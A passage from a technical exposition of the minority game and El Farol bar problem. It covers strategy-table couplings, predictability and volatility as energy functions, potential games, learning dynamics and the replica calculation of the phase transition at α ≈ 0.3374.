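Most of these differences don't affect behaviour. Forecasts of 5 and 58 both lead a person to go to the bar. If 59 people come, both were good advice, whereas a forecast of 61 would have wrongly kept the person at home even though it missed by only two. Challet and colleagues therefore replace the forecast with the decision it leads to. A strategy becomes a lookup table with one instruction, go or stay, for each possible record.

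In the simplified record, players remember only whether each past week's attendance was above or below capacity. With a memory of k weeks there are P = 2^k possible histories, and the current history is the public signal, written μ. A memory of three weeks gives 8 signals and 2⁸ = 256 possible tables.

At the start, each player receives S random tables and keeps them for the whole game. In a bar with 60 seats for 100 people, each entry is "go" with probability about 0.6. These tables are the game's quenched disorder. Each player keeps a score for all S tables, including those not in use, and follows the one with the highest score. If 70 people come to the 60-seat bar, every table that recommended going loses 10 points and every table that recommended staying home gains 10.

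With this simplification, players can no longer distinguish an attendance of 61 from one of 100, and they cannot invent new rules. Arthur expected that more intelligent rules would not change his results qualitatively.

### The minority game and its early simulations

If the capacity is half the number of players, the two actions are equivalent and the game becomes the minority game of Challet and Zhang (*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*). An odd number N of players each choose −1 or +1, and those on the smaller side win a point. The signal is the list of the last k winning sides. Each player has S random tables, whose entries are −1 or +1 with equal probability. After every round, each table that would have picked the winning side gains a virtual point, whether or not its owner used it.

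Let a_i be player i's action and let A = Σ a_i be the attendance, counted as the number of players on side +1 minus the number on side −1. Its ideal value is 0. The volatility is the long-run average of its square:

$$\sigma^2 = \langle A^2\rangle .$$

If everyone tosses a coin, σ² = N. With 101 players, the two sides then typically differ by about 8, so about 46.5 players win on average, out of a possible 50.

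Most of the exact results use a slightly different payoff, −a_i A, so each winner gains |A| and each loser loses |A|. The total payoff is then −A², and σ² is the players' average total loss per round. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, report that this change does not qualitatively alter the collective behaviour. The El Farol problem has the same structure, except that A is measured from the bar's comfort level.

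Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated games with 11 to 1,001 players and two tables each. With 101 players and short memories, the volatility was far higher than with coin tossing. It reached a minimum, below the coin-tossing value, at a memory of six rounds and then rose slowly back towards that value. When they plotted σ²/N against 2^k/N, the games of all sizes fell on nearly the same curve. The number of signals and the number of players therefore matter mainly through the information ratio

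$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N}.$$

Savit and colleagues put the minimum near α = 0.5. Memory is a whole number of rounds, so with 101 players the closest available values are 0.32 and 0.63. Challet and Marsili compared games of different sizes in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* and found that the minimum probably lies at the phase transition, near 0.34. Savit and colleagues count only the members of one side, so their σ² is a quarter of the one here, and coin tossing gives N/4 in their plots.

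Crowding explains the high volatility at small α. The first time a signal appears, the players split about evenly. If side +1 wins, every table with +1 for that signal gains a point, and players who own such a table tend to use it the next time the signal appears. With two tables each, about three quarters of the players own one. Side +1 is then overcrowded, so the tables with −1 gain a point, the scores are level again and the cycle restarts. Large imbalances occur every second time a signal appears, and σ grows in proportion to N instead of √N.

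de Cara, Pla and Guinea, in *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model*, found a matching pattern in their own simulations. In much of this regime, half of all rounds fall in a central peak around an even split, and a quarter fall in each of two peaks on either side.

Changing the players' tables during the game can reduce the waste. Challet and Zhang regularly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best one, sometimes giving the copy one new table, and the fluctuations fell over time. When they allowed only perfect copies, the waste was enormous.

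### Splitting each player's tables

The couplings are easiest to derive when S = 2. Call a player's tables + and −, and let s_i = ±1 indicate which one player i is using. Challet and Marsili split the two tables into a common part and a difference:

$$\omega_i^\mu = \frac{a_{+,i}^\mu + a_{-,i}^\mu}{2}, \qquad \xi_i^\mu = \frac{a_{+,i}^\mu - a_{-,i}^\mu}{2}.$$

Player i's action on signal μ is then ω_i + ξ_i s_i. If the tables agree on that signal, ξ_i is 0 and the player takes the action ω_i whichever table is in use. If they disagree, ω_i is 0 and the action depends on s_i. Random tables disagree on about half of the signals. Adding up all the players gives

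$$A^\mu = \Omega^\mu + \sum_i \xi_i^\mu s_i, \qquad \Omega^\mu = \sum_i \omega_i^\mu .$$

For each signal, attendance is a fixed term plus the contributions of the players whose tables disagree. In Arthur's bar, with tables that recommend going 60% of the time, about 36 of the 100 people go on a given signal whichever table they use, about 16 stay at home whichever table they use, and about 48 go or stay depending on the table. Attendance can therefore vary between about 36 and 84.

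### Predictability and the couplings

Let m_i be the average of s_i. This is player i's mean choice, but the two options are now the player's two tables, not the two sides. The average attendance on signal μ is Ω^μ + Σ ξ_i^μ m_i. If it is positive, an outsider who sees the signal should choose −1. The predictability H is the mean square of these averages over all signals:

$$H = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\Big(\Omega^\mu + \sum_i \xi_i^\mu m_i\Big)^2 .$$

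This formula assumes that all signals are equally frequent, which is a good approximation in the minority game but can fail in a biased bar. Expanding the square gives

$$H = \frac1P\sum_\mu (\Omega^\mu)^2 + 2\sum_i b_i m_i + \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\, m_i m_j,$$

$$b_i = \frac1P\sum_\mu \Omega^\mu \xi_i^\mu, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac1P\sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu .$$

H is therefore quadratic in the mean choices, like the energy of a magnet. The coupling J_ij between two players is the average over signals of the product of their differences ξ. It is the same in both directions, so the reciprocity Γ is 1. With the payoff −a_i A, using table + instead of − raises player i's average payoff by −2(b_i + Σ_{j≠i} J_ij m_j). The minus sign reverses the convention of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, so two players with a positive J_ij now do better with opposite choices.

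The sum in H includes the terms with i = j. The self-coupling J_ii is the share of signals on which player i's tables disagree, about 1/2. It reflects the player's own effect on the total.

Volatility includes the same systematic part as H, plus the noise from players who switch between tables. For a given signal, player i's switching adds a variance of (ξ_i^μ)²(1 − m_i²). If the players switch independently of each other, averaging over signals gives the relation in Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*:

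$$\sigma^2 = H + \sum_i J_{ii}\,(1-m_i^2) \;\approx\; H + \frac12\sum_i (1-m_i^2).$$

If every player tosses a coin to choose a table, all m_i are 0. H is then about N/2, because the fixed terms Ω^μ remain predictable. Switching between tables adds another N/2 to the volatility, for a total of about N. The volatility is also N when players toss a coin to choose a side, but in that case H = 0 and all of the volatility is noise.

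The independence assumption fails at small α if players react sharply to their scores. When H = 0, the relation limits σ²/N to about 1/2, but simulated values at small α can be far above 1 because the crowding cycle makes players switch together. In their El Farol paper, Challet and colleagues add a term for these collective fluctuations. The term is practically zero above the transition and grows like 1/α when α is small.

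H also covers only forecasts based on the signals the players see. Savit and colleagues found that, in a game with 101 players and a memory of four rounds, each side won half the time after every possible four-round history. After five-round histories the odds were uneven, so an outsider who remembered five rounds could still have made useful forecasts.

### Three players and four signals

A memory of two rounds gives four signals. Suppose three players have the tables below, where each cell shows the action under table +, then under table −.

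| Signal | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Attendance A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | s₁ + s₂ − s₃ |
| 2 | +1, +1 | −1, −1 | +1, −1 | s₃ |
| 3 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | +1, +1 | 1 − s₁ − s₂ |
| 4 | +1, +1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 1 + s₂ + s₃ |

On signal 2, for example, players 1 and 2 have no choice and cancel each other out, so the attendance depends only on player 3. The differences ξ over the four signals are (1, 0, −1, 0) for player 1, (1, 0, −1, 1) for player 2 and (−1, 1, 0, 1) for player 3. Multiplying them signal by signal and averaging gives

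$$J_{12} = \frac{1+0+1+0}{4} = \frac12, \qquad J_{13} = \frac{-1+0+0+0}{4} = -\frac14, \qquad J_{23} = \frac{-1+0+0+1}{4} = 0 .$$

Players 1 and 2 therefore do worse when both use table + or both use table −, whereas players 1 and 3 do better when their tables have the same label. Players 2 and 3 have no net effect on each other, because their + tables disagree on signal 1 and agree on signal 4. All three players respond to the same total A, but the couplings differ because switching tables changes A only on some signals, in directions that depend on the player's tables.

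Three of the eight combinations of tables, (+, −, +), (+, −, −) and (−, +, −), keep A at +1 or −1 on every signal, so the volatility σ² is 1, the lowest possible value with three players. The highest volatility, σ² = 5, occurs at (−, −, +), where players 1 and 2 use the same label and players 1 and 3 use different ones, the opposite of what their couplings favour. If each player chooses between their tables by coin toss, H = 0.5 and σ² = 2.5.

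Predictability H is lowest, at 1/6, when player 1 always uses table +, player 2 uses table − five times out of six and player 3 tosses a coin. The waste σ² is then 4/3. In the combination (+, −, −), σ² is only 1, but H is also 1 because an outsider could forecast every round perfectly. Minimising predictability is therefore different from minimising waste, and players who learn from their tables' scores lower H rather than σ².

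### Couplings in a large game

In a large game, J_ij is the average of P products, each of which is 0 with probability 3/4 and otherwise +1 or −1. J_ij has mean zero and a typical size of 1/(2√P), which is about 0.06 with 101 players and 64 signals. At a fixed α the couplings shrink like 1/√N, as in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, and about half of them are negative.

These couplings are not independent, unlike those in that model. With 101 players and a memory of two rounds, all 5,050 pairwise couplings depend on only 404 values of ξ. Challet and Marsili compare this structure to neural network models in which the ξ_i^μ are stored memory patterns.

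This structure also helps explain why α matters. For H to be zero, the average attendance must be zero on each of the P signals, which gives P equations for the N mean choices. With many more players than signals, these equations usually have many solutions. But each mean choice must lie between −1 and +1, so having slightly more players than signals isn't enough to make H zero. The transition at α = 0.3374 corresponds to about three players per signal.

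The fixed terms Ω^μ also matter. If each player's two tables are exact opposites, every Ω^μ and every b_i is zero, so H is already zero when everyone picks tables at random. Every J_ii is 1, and the relation gives σ² = N, the same as if players tossed coins. In simulations of this case, Challet and Marsili found that σ² was at least N at every α.

The same derivation works when there are several totals. *Spin Glass Mapping of the Parallel Minority Game* (Tyagi, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies players who each choose between two of many sites, and measures waste by how unevenly the players are spread across the sites. A site takes the place of a signal, and the couplings are 0, ±1/4 or ±1/2, depending on which sites two players share. Most of the couplings are zero, because two players interact only if they share a site, and with 101 sites only about 4% of pairs do. The game is therefore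 closer to a sparse network than to the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which every spin acts on every other, and Tyagi and colleagues go too far in identifying it with that model.

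## Learning as descent on an energy function

A physicist can work out where a cold magnet settles without following each spin, because the magnet's energy falls until it reaches a minimum. The same method works for a game if learning always lowers some function of all the players' choices. Marsili and colleagues found such a function for the minority game and the modified El Farol problem.

### The slow-time limit

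Suppose each player has two tables and receives the payoff −a_i A. After every round, a player adds −aA/P to the score of each table, where a is the action that the table recommends for the current signal. With 101 players, P = 64 signals and an attendance of A = 9, one round changes a score by only 0.14, and a table's score reflects its quality only after most of the signals have appeared. Mean choices therefore change over about P rounds, so the natural time variable is the slow time τ = t/P.

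Now consider a small step of τ that still contains many rounds. The mean choices barely move during it, while the signal and the players' actual choices vary from round to round. Marsili and colleagues therefore replaced the sum of the updates with its average. On average, the gap between player i's two scores changes at the rate −2(b_i + Σ_j J_ij m_j). Since m_i is tanh of β/2 times that gap,

$$\frac{dm_i}{d\tau} = -\beta\,(1-m_i^2)\Big(b_i + \sum_j J_{ij} m_j\Big).$$

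The sum includes j = i, because the attendance that enters the scores contains the player's own action. The bracket is exactly half the slope of the predictability H with respect to m_i, so

$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = \sum_i \frac{\partial H}{\partial m_i}\frac{dm_i}{d\tau} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i (1-m_i^2)\Big(\frac{\partial H}{\partial m_i}\Big)^2 \le 0 .$$

Every term in the last sum is a square times a nonnegative number, so H never rises. Learning stops when each player either always uses one table or has two tables whose scores grow equally fast. The proof works for any set of tables, and β may differ between players. The randomness of the tables becomes useful only later, for calculating how low H gets.

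Forgetting does not spoil the argument. If players lose a share δ of each score per round, so that the forgetting rate is λ = δ/β, the function that falls is

$$H + \lambda P \sum_i \big[(1+m_i)\ln(1+m_i) + (1-m_i)\ln(1-m_i)\big].$$

The added term is zero when a player picks tables at random and largest when the player always picks the same one, so it pushes every player towards randomising. Challet and colleagues treat this term as a positive temperature for the same energy H.

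### Why these players stop short of an equilibrium

In the game with three players and four signals, learning stops where H is lowest. There, player 1 always uses table +, player 2 uses table − five times out of six, and player 3 uses each table half the time.

This is not a Nash equilibrium. Against these opponents, player 2 would earn one point more per round with table − than with table +. This difference doesn't appear in the scores, because whenever player 2 uses table −, attendance shifts towards the side that table − recommends, and table − loses points relative to table +. When player 2 uses table − five times out of six, this loss exactly cancels its real advantage. Marsili and colleagues compare this to Murphy's law, since a table does well until its owner starts using it.

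The effect persists in a large crowd, even though a single player changes the attendance by a fraction of only about 1/√N. Player i responds to the attendance multiplied by ξ_i and averaged over all the signals. The other players' contributions to this average vary in sign and largely cancel, leaving a number of order 1. The player's own contribution, J_ii m_i, has the same sign on every signal where the tables differ, and it can reach about 1/2 however many players there are.

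### Players who allow for their own influence

Suppose instead that players know what each table would have earned if they had used it, accounting for the resulting change in attendance. Table a would have earned −aA₋ᵢ − 1, where A₋ᵢ is the attendance without player i. The −1 comes from the player's own action and is the same for both tables, so it cancels when they are compared, and the sum in the learning equation runs only over j ≠ i.

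The volatility has the matching slope. In the relation σ² = H + Σ J_ii(1 − m_i²), the squares m_i² in H cancel against those in the second term, which leaves

$$\sigma^2 = \text{constant} + 2\sum_i b_i m_i + \sum_{i\neq j} J_{ij}\, m_i m_j .$$

Half the slope of σ² with respect to m_i is b_i + Σ_{j≠i} J_ij m_j, so the same steps as before show that σ² never rises. Since σ² is the players' total loss, players who care only about their own payoffs reduce the loss of the whole group. Players who allow for only part of their own influence descend a blend of H and σ².

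With the other players' choices fixed, σ² is linear in m_i. Unless the line is flat, σ² is lowest at one end of the range of m_i, and learning moves the player towards that end. Apart from ties, play therefore ends with each player using a single table and unable to gain by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Because players no longer switch at random, σ² equals H, and all the remaining waste is forecastable. It persists because no player has a table that would exploit it.

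### One valley or many

H is an average of squares of linear functions of the mean choices m_i, so along any straight line it is flat or curves upwards. The allowed states, with every m_i between −1 and +1, form a box, so the line between two allowed states stays inside it. Suppose learning got stuck in a state with H = 3 while another state had H = 1. On the line between them, H would lie on or below the straight slope from 3 down to 1, so it would start falling immediately and learning could not have been stuck. All the resting states therefore have the same H and form one connected set.

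H has a single minimum if the players who still mix their tables are fewer than the signals. If they outnumber the signals, they can shift their choices together without changing the average attendance on any signal, so H stays at its minimum. *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game* (Marsili and Challet) places the transition where the two numbers are equal. This happens at α = 0.3374, where about 34% of the players mix and 66% always use the same table. Above the transition, the players' initial scores have no effect on where they end up. Below it, H reaches zero and the final state depends on the initial scores.

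The volatility has no squared terms m_i², and this changes its shape completely. The curvatures of a quadratic function, taken along its principal directions, add up to twice the sum of the coefficients of its squared terms, which here is zero. If σ² curves upwards in some directions, it must curve downwards in others. In the three-player game with player 3 on table −, it is simply

$$\sigma^2 = 2 + m_1 m_2 .$$

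The lowest value of σ² is 1, which occurs when players 1 and 2 use opposite tables. They can do this in two ways. To move gradually from one to the other, the players would have to pass through a state where σ² is at least 2. Learning never raises σ², so they stay in whichever valley they reach first. In large games the number of valleys grows exponentially with N.

| | Players treat the total as given | Players allow fully for their own influence |
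|---|---|---|
| Function that learning lowers | predictability H | volatility σ² |
| Shape | one valley, sometimes with a flat floor | many valleys |
| Choices at rest | some players mix | everyone uses one table |
| Nash equilibrium | usually not | yes |
| σ² in the three-player game | 4/3 | 1 |
| H in the three-player game | 1/6 | 1 |

Giving players more tables also has opposite effects in the two cases. In the simulations of Marsili and colleagues, equilibria became less wasteful as players received more tables. When players treated the total as given, extra tables eventually pushed the waste back up towards the coin-tossing level. Each player has a reason to want more tables as long as the attendance is predictable, but they all do worse when everyone gets them.

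### Potential games and reciprocity

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied games with a common function of this kind in 1996 and called them potential games. An exact potential is a function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. In the minority game with fixed tables, −σ²/2 is an exact potential. For example, if player 3 switches from table + to table − while player 1 uses − and player 2 uses +, player 3's payoff rises by 1 and σ² falls from 3 to 1, so −σ²/2 also rises by 1. H plays the same role for the scores of players who ignore their own influence, but not for their payoffs.

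Not every game has a potential. According to *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026), a potential exists exactly when, for any two players who switch actions one after the other while everyone else stays fixed, the movers' gains always add up to the same total whichever player switches first. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) uses an equivalent condition, that the movers' gains around every closed loop of four switches sum to zero. Every symmetric two-action game meets this condition, including the prisoner's dilemma.

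In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, the gains around such a loop add up to 4(J₁₂ − J₂₁) or its negative, depending on the direction. The biases cancel. An exact potential therefore requires J_ij = J_ji for every pair, which means a reciprocity of Γ = 1. Matching pennies, with J₁₂ = 1 and J₂₁ = −1, fails as badly as possible:

| Choices of 1 and 2 | Who switches | Mover's gain |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | player 2 | 2 |
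| +1, −1 | player 1 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | player 2 | 2 |
| −1, +1 | player 1 | 2 |

After four switches, each an improvement for the player who switches, the players are back where they started. A potential would have to rise by 8 over this cycle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. The cycle also rules out any function that rises at every improvement, whatever the amount. Gradual learning cycles too. Without forgetting, the two mean choices follow dm₁/dt = (1 − m₁²)m₂ and dm₂/dt = −(1 − m₂²)m₁, up to the choice of time unit. The product (1 − m₁²)(1 − m₂²) then stays constant, and the players circle forever around the point where both toss fair coins.

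*Nonatomic Non-Cooperative Neighbourhood Balancing Games* (2023) reaches the same condition for network games with continuous choices. Differentiating a potential with respect to two players' choices must give the same result in either order, so no potential exists when their couplings are unequal.

The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. If J₁₂ = 2 and J₂₁ = 1, the loop test fails, but both players want to match and soon stop switching. Halving player 1's payoffs makes the couplings equal without changing player 1's preferences. Such rescaling rarely helps in a large random game, because there are only N payoff scales to adjust and N(N − 1)/2 pairs of couplings to make equal.

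The minority game passes the test because J_ij is an average of the products ξ_i ξ_j, which are the same for both players. It would fail if some players wanted to be in the majority, because they would want to match the minority-seeking players, who would want to differ from them. Economies contain both kinds of relationship. Garnier-Brun and colleagues give the examples of a supplier and a client, who benefit each other, and a predator and its prey, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

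### A correction to the slow-time limit

The derivation is weakest where it replaces a sum by its average. The random part of the sum has a variance of about N/P = 1/α, which does not shrink as the game grows. Marsili and colleagues argued that this part becomes negligible in a large game because only about one in P of the terms in its variance is nonzero, but each of those terms is of order A², which is about N.

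Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington (2000) objected in *Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game* that the fluctuations persist in the limit of many players. They described learning as random motion with a drift down the slope of H.

Marsili and Challet then redid the derivation and agreed that there is noise. In their equations, the noise in each score has a variance of σ²/(αN) per unit of slow time. If σ²/N and α are both 0.5, a score wanders by about 1 over P rounds, which is comparable to its systematic drift. H calculated from the players' current choices can therefore rise, and it is sure to fall only in the limit of very small β.

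With this correction, the minimum of H still gives the frequency with which each player uses each table, at any finite β. In the long run, the gap between a player's two scores either has no trend or grows without limit. If it has no trend, the slope of H with respect to that player's average choice m_i is zero. If it grows, the player always uses the better-scoring table, and H could only fall further if m_i went beyond ±1. These are exactly the conditions for a minimum of H, and they hold whatever the size of the noise because its average is zero.

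β affects the volatility σ² only below the transition. There, the fluctuations of the players who mix are correlated, which increases σ², whereas above the transition these players fluctuate independently of each other. With α = 0.1 and equal starting scores, Marsili and Challet's formulas give σ² ≈ 0.44N for very small β and about 0.55N at β = 0.1. Crowding becomes severe at β ≈ 2.6. Although β entered the model as an inverse temperature for each player, raising it makes the group noisier, as a higher temperature would.

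The strength of the noise depends on σ², which itself depends on the noise, so the two have to be solved for together. The results agree closely with simulations, but they assume that the noise is equally strong for every signal, which Marsili and Challet could not prove in general. Players whose starting scores strongly favor one table waste less and are less prone to crowding.

Players who fully account for their own influence each end up using a single table. Because they no longer switch between tables, the noise has no effect on their choices, and Marsili and Challet conclude that they still reach a Nash equilibrium.

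## The replica calculation for the minority game and El Farol

Players who treat the total as given settle where the predictability H is lowest. A computer can find this minimum for one set of tables, and the replica method finds its value per player for almost every large set at once. Marsili and colleagues did the calculation for any number of tables per player, and the version below uses two.

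### Why the logarithm has to be averaged

The starting point is a partition function, as for the ground state of a magnet. Since H depends on the mean choices, Z is now an integral over all of them, each running from −1 to +1:

$$Z = \int e^{-H/T}\, dm_1 \cdots dm_N, \qquad \min H = -\lim_{T\to 0} T \ln Z .$$

The temperature T is only a device for finding the minimum and has nothing to do with the players' sharpness β.

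Z depends on the tables, so we need its typical value, which we get by averaging ln Z over all possible tables. Averaging Z first and then taking the logarithm can give the wrong answer, because rare games can dominate the average. Suppose nearly all games have Z = e^(0.5N), but a fraction e^(−0.1N) of them have Z = e^(0.7N). With 100 players, the rare kind turns up about once in 22,000 draws. It contributes e^(−10) × e^(70) = e^(60) to the average of Z, while all the other games together contribute only e^(50). Averaging Z first therefore gives (1/N) ln Z = 0.6, although the value is 0.5 in nearly every game. Adding players makes the rare kind rarer, but the answer stays at 0.6. Averaging ln Z gives 0.50001 at N = 100, because the rare games count only in proportion to their number.

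In the minority game, the shortcut predicts that the lowest H per player is zero at every information ratio α, but the correct value at α = 1 is 0.148.

### Copies of the same game

Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, but averaging powers of Z is manageable. The replica method connects the two through the identity

$$\langle \ln Z\rangle = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{\langle Z^n\rangle - 1}{n},$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the tables. For a single number, say Z = 20, the fraction on the right is 3.04 at n = 0.01 and 3.000 at n = 0.001, and the logarithm is 2.996.

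Taking a small power of Z also reduces the influence of rare games on the average. In the example above, typical games contribute e^(0.5nN) to the average of Zⁿ and rare games contribute e^((0.7n − 0.1)N), so typical games dominate when n is below 1/2.

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies, or replicas, of one game. The copies have the same tables, but each has its own mean choices. The method derives a formula for whole n, then extends it to n = 0 without proof. In the two-outcome example, extending the results for n = 1, 2 and 3 to n = 0 would give nonsense, so a replica result needs an independent check.

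The average over the tables is difficult at first because H contains the square of the attendance on each signal, which multiplies every player's choice by every other player's. A standard identity, often called Gaussian linearisation, removes the square:

$$e^{-x^2/2} = \text{average of } e^{\,\mathrm{i}xz} \text{ over a standard normal number } z ,$$

where i is the square root of −1. Each copy and each signal gets its own z. The attendance now appears only to the first power in the exponent. Since it is a sum over players, the exponential is a product with one factor for each table entry.

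Each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so averaging a factor e^(ic × entry) gives cos c. In a large game c is small, and cos c is very close to e^(−c²/2). At c = 0.1 the two values are 0.995004 and 0.995012. The approximation depends only on the mean and variance of the entries. Marsili and colleagues point out that tables filled with any other random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1 therefore give the same results.

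### Overlaps

After this average the random tables are gone, and for each signal the copies a and b are linked by

$$\exp\Big[-\frac{1}{2\alpha T}\sum_{a,b} z_a z_b\,(1+Q_{ab})\Big], \qquad Q_{ab} = \frac1N\sum_i m_i^a m_i^b .$$

Q_ab is the overlap of the two copies, and it is large if the same players favour the same tables in both. The overlap of a copy with itself, Q_aa, is the average squared mean choice, which is 1 if every player always uses one table and 0 if everyone tosses a coin to choose. The 1 in 1 + Q_ab comes from the fixed terms Ω, the part of attendance that does not depend on which tables the players choose.

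Averaging over the z's, which is an ordinary Gaussian integral, gives the same factor for each of the P = αN signals. Together they multiply to

$$\exp\Big[-\frac{\alpha N}{2}\ln\det\Big(\delta_{ab}+\frac{1+Q_{ab}}{\alpha T}\Big)\Big],$$

where δ_ab is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise. The mean choices of N players in n copies now matter only through the overlaps, of which there are n(n + 1)/2. It remains to count how many combinations of mean choices produce a given set of overlaps. With one extra variable for each overlap, this count splits into N identical integrals, each about a single player in all n copies.

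Both factors are exponential in N, so for large N a single set of overlaps, the saddle point, dominates the integral. Finding the saddle point replaces the integral over all the players' choices.

### Why one valley makes the copies alike

The saddle-point equations for a general table of overlaps are still too many to solve as n goes to zero. Marsili and colleagues therefore make the replica-symmetric assumption that every copy has the same overlap Q with itself and every pair of copies has the same overlap q. This is justified here because H has only one valley and every copy sits near its minimum at low temperature, so there is no reason for some pairs of copies to resemble each other more than others. Challet and colleagues found that the symmetric solution of the minority game is stable at every α. The assumption fails for players who allow for their own influence, because they can settle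 in many different valleys.

With only two different overlaps, the determinant is easy to write down for any n. Its logarithm, divided by n, has a simple limit as n goes to zero:

$$\ln(1+\chi) + \frac{1+q}{\alpha T(1+\chi)}, \qquad \chi = \frac{Q-q}{\alpha T}.$$

As T goes to zero, all the copies converge on the same minimum and q approaches Q. The gap Q − q shrinks in proportion to T, so χ stays finite. The gap measures how far thermal fluctuations move the mean choices away from the minimum. These fluctuations are larger in a system that responds more strongly to a small push, so χ is the susceptibility, the response of the mean choices to such a push.

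### One player's choice

The N identical integrals leave a problem about one player, who chooses a mean choice m between −1 and +1 to minimise

$$\frac{m^2}{2(1+\chi)} - h\,m .$$

Here h is how much more table + would earn per round than table −, on average, if the player were absent. Across players, h follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2H/P. The squared term is the penalty from the player's own effect on the scores. The factor 1 + χ reduces this penalty from m²/2 because the other players adjust to offset part of that effect.

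The solution is

$$m = \frac{z}{\zeta}\ \text{ if } |z|\le\zeta, \qquad m = \pm 1 \text{ with the sign of } z \text{ otherwise,}$$

where z is a standard normal number that differs between players and ζ is the same for all of them. Players with |z| above ζ always use one table, and physicists call them frozen. Their share is

$$\varphi = 1-\operatorname{erf}\!\big(\zeta/\sqrt2\big),$$

the probability that a standard normal number lies outside the range from −ζ to ζ.

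Since Q is the average of m² over all players, it follows from ζ:

$$Q(\zeta) = \varphi + \frac{1}{\zeta^2}\Big[1-\varphi-\zeta\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;e^{-\zeta^2/2}\Big].$$

The first term comes from the frozen players and the second from everyone else. The remaining equations are

$$\frac{\alpha}{\zeta^2} = 1+Q(\zeta), \qquad \chi = \frac{1-\varphi}{\alpha-(1-\varphi)},$$

$$\frac HN = \frac{1+Q}{2(1+\chi)^2}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{N} = \frac HN + \frac{1-Q}{2}.$$

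The first equation determines ζ for a given α, and the others then follow. If the players did not adapt, H/N would be (1 + Q)/2, the variance of a sum of random entries. By adapting, the players together reduce it by a factor of (1 + χ)².

At α = 1, ζ = 0.789 solves the first equation. Then:

- φ = 0.430, so 43% of the players are frozen. Half of them always use table + and half always use table −.
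- Q = 0.605 and χ = 0.570/0.430 = 1.33.
- H/N = 1.605/(2 × 2.33²) = 0.148.
- σ²/N = 0.148 + 0.395/2 = 0.346.

The average player thus loses 0.346 points per round, compared with 1 point if everyone tosses a coin. With 1,000 players, the two sides typically differ by about 19 instead of 32. The 57% of players who are not frozen are spread fairly evenly between the two extremes. A player freezes if one table would beat the other by more than 1/(1 + χ) = 0.43 points per round. If the other players did not adjust, this threshold would be 1 point.

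The same steps for other values of α give:

| α | Frozen players | Q | χ | H/N | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3374 | 66% | 0.772 | infinite | 0 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.721 | 4.56 | 0.028 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.605 | 1.33 | 0.148 | 0.346 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.450 | 0.61 | 0.279 | 0.554 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.227 | 0.24 | 0.401 | 0.788 |

When signals greatly outnumber players, nobody can learn much about any one signal. Almost everyone keeps mixing, and σ²/N is close to 1 − 1/α.

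### The critical point

The formula for χ has α − (1 − φ) in the denominator, so χ becomes infinite when 1 − φ = α. As before, the transition comes where the unfrozen players are exactly as many as the signals. Substituting α = 1 − φ into α/ζ² = 1 + Q cancels most of the terms and leaves

$$1+\varphi = \sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\frac{e^{-\zeta^2/2}}{\zeta}.$$

The solution is ζ = 0.436, which gives φ = 0.6626 and α_c = 0.3374. Near this point, the predictability H is proportional to (α − α_c)² and χ is proportional to 1/(α − α_c). At the transition H is zero, and all the remaining waste, 0.114N, comes from players switching between their tables.

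De Martino and Marsili reach the condition 1 − φ = α by considering how quickly the players recover from a small disturbance. The slowest recovery is governed by the smallest eigenvalue of the couplings between unfrozen players, which random matrix theory puts at

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\sqrt{(1-\varphi)/\alpha}\Big)^2 .$$

This is 0.16 at α = 5, 0.03 at α = 1 and zero at the transition, where some disturbances are never corrected. The formulas above do not apply below α_c, where the minimum is no longer a single state.

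Similar counts appear in other models that De Martino and Marsili review. In one, drivers choose every day between two routes through a network of 200 streets. Traffic becomes even across the streets at about three drivers per street, which corresponds to the three players per signal in the minority game. Above that density, drivers who always take the route they expect to be faster cause larger fluctuations than drivers who pick at random. In another model, species compete for resources, and the replica calculation is nearly the same, with population sizes in place of mean choices. An extinct species corresponds to a frozen player. The transition occurs when the number of surviving species equals the number of resources. If all resources are equally abundant, this happens at two species per resource, and half of the species survive.

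### Comparison with simulations

Challet and colleagues compared the formula for the waste σ² with simulations using 64 signals. Above the transition, the formula agreed with both the learning players and a direct numerical minimisation of H. Marsili and colleagues simulated 101 players with two to five tables each, running the game for 100P rounds before measuring and averaging over 100 draws of the tables. Their players always used their highest-scoring table, the opposite extreme from the slow learning that the theory first assumed, but the results still followed the predicted curves above the transition. Below it, the simulated waste rose much faster than the formula predicts because of crowding.

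An independent derivation is a better check on the step to n = 0 than a simulation of 101 players. In *Generating functional analysis of batch minority games with arbitrary strategy numbers*, Shayeghi and Coolen follow the players' scores through time, which requires neither copies nor an energy function. Their players update their scores only after seeing all the signals. For two tables, they obtain the same critical point, 0.337, and a formula for H of the same form, so the replica step is unlikely to introduce an error here.

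The formula for σ² is less certain than the one for H because it assumes that players switch tables independently of each other. Shayeghi and Coolen derive two approximations for σ². One is the formula above, but the other fits simulations of their version of the game better.

### More tables per player

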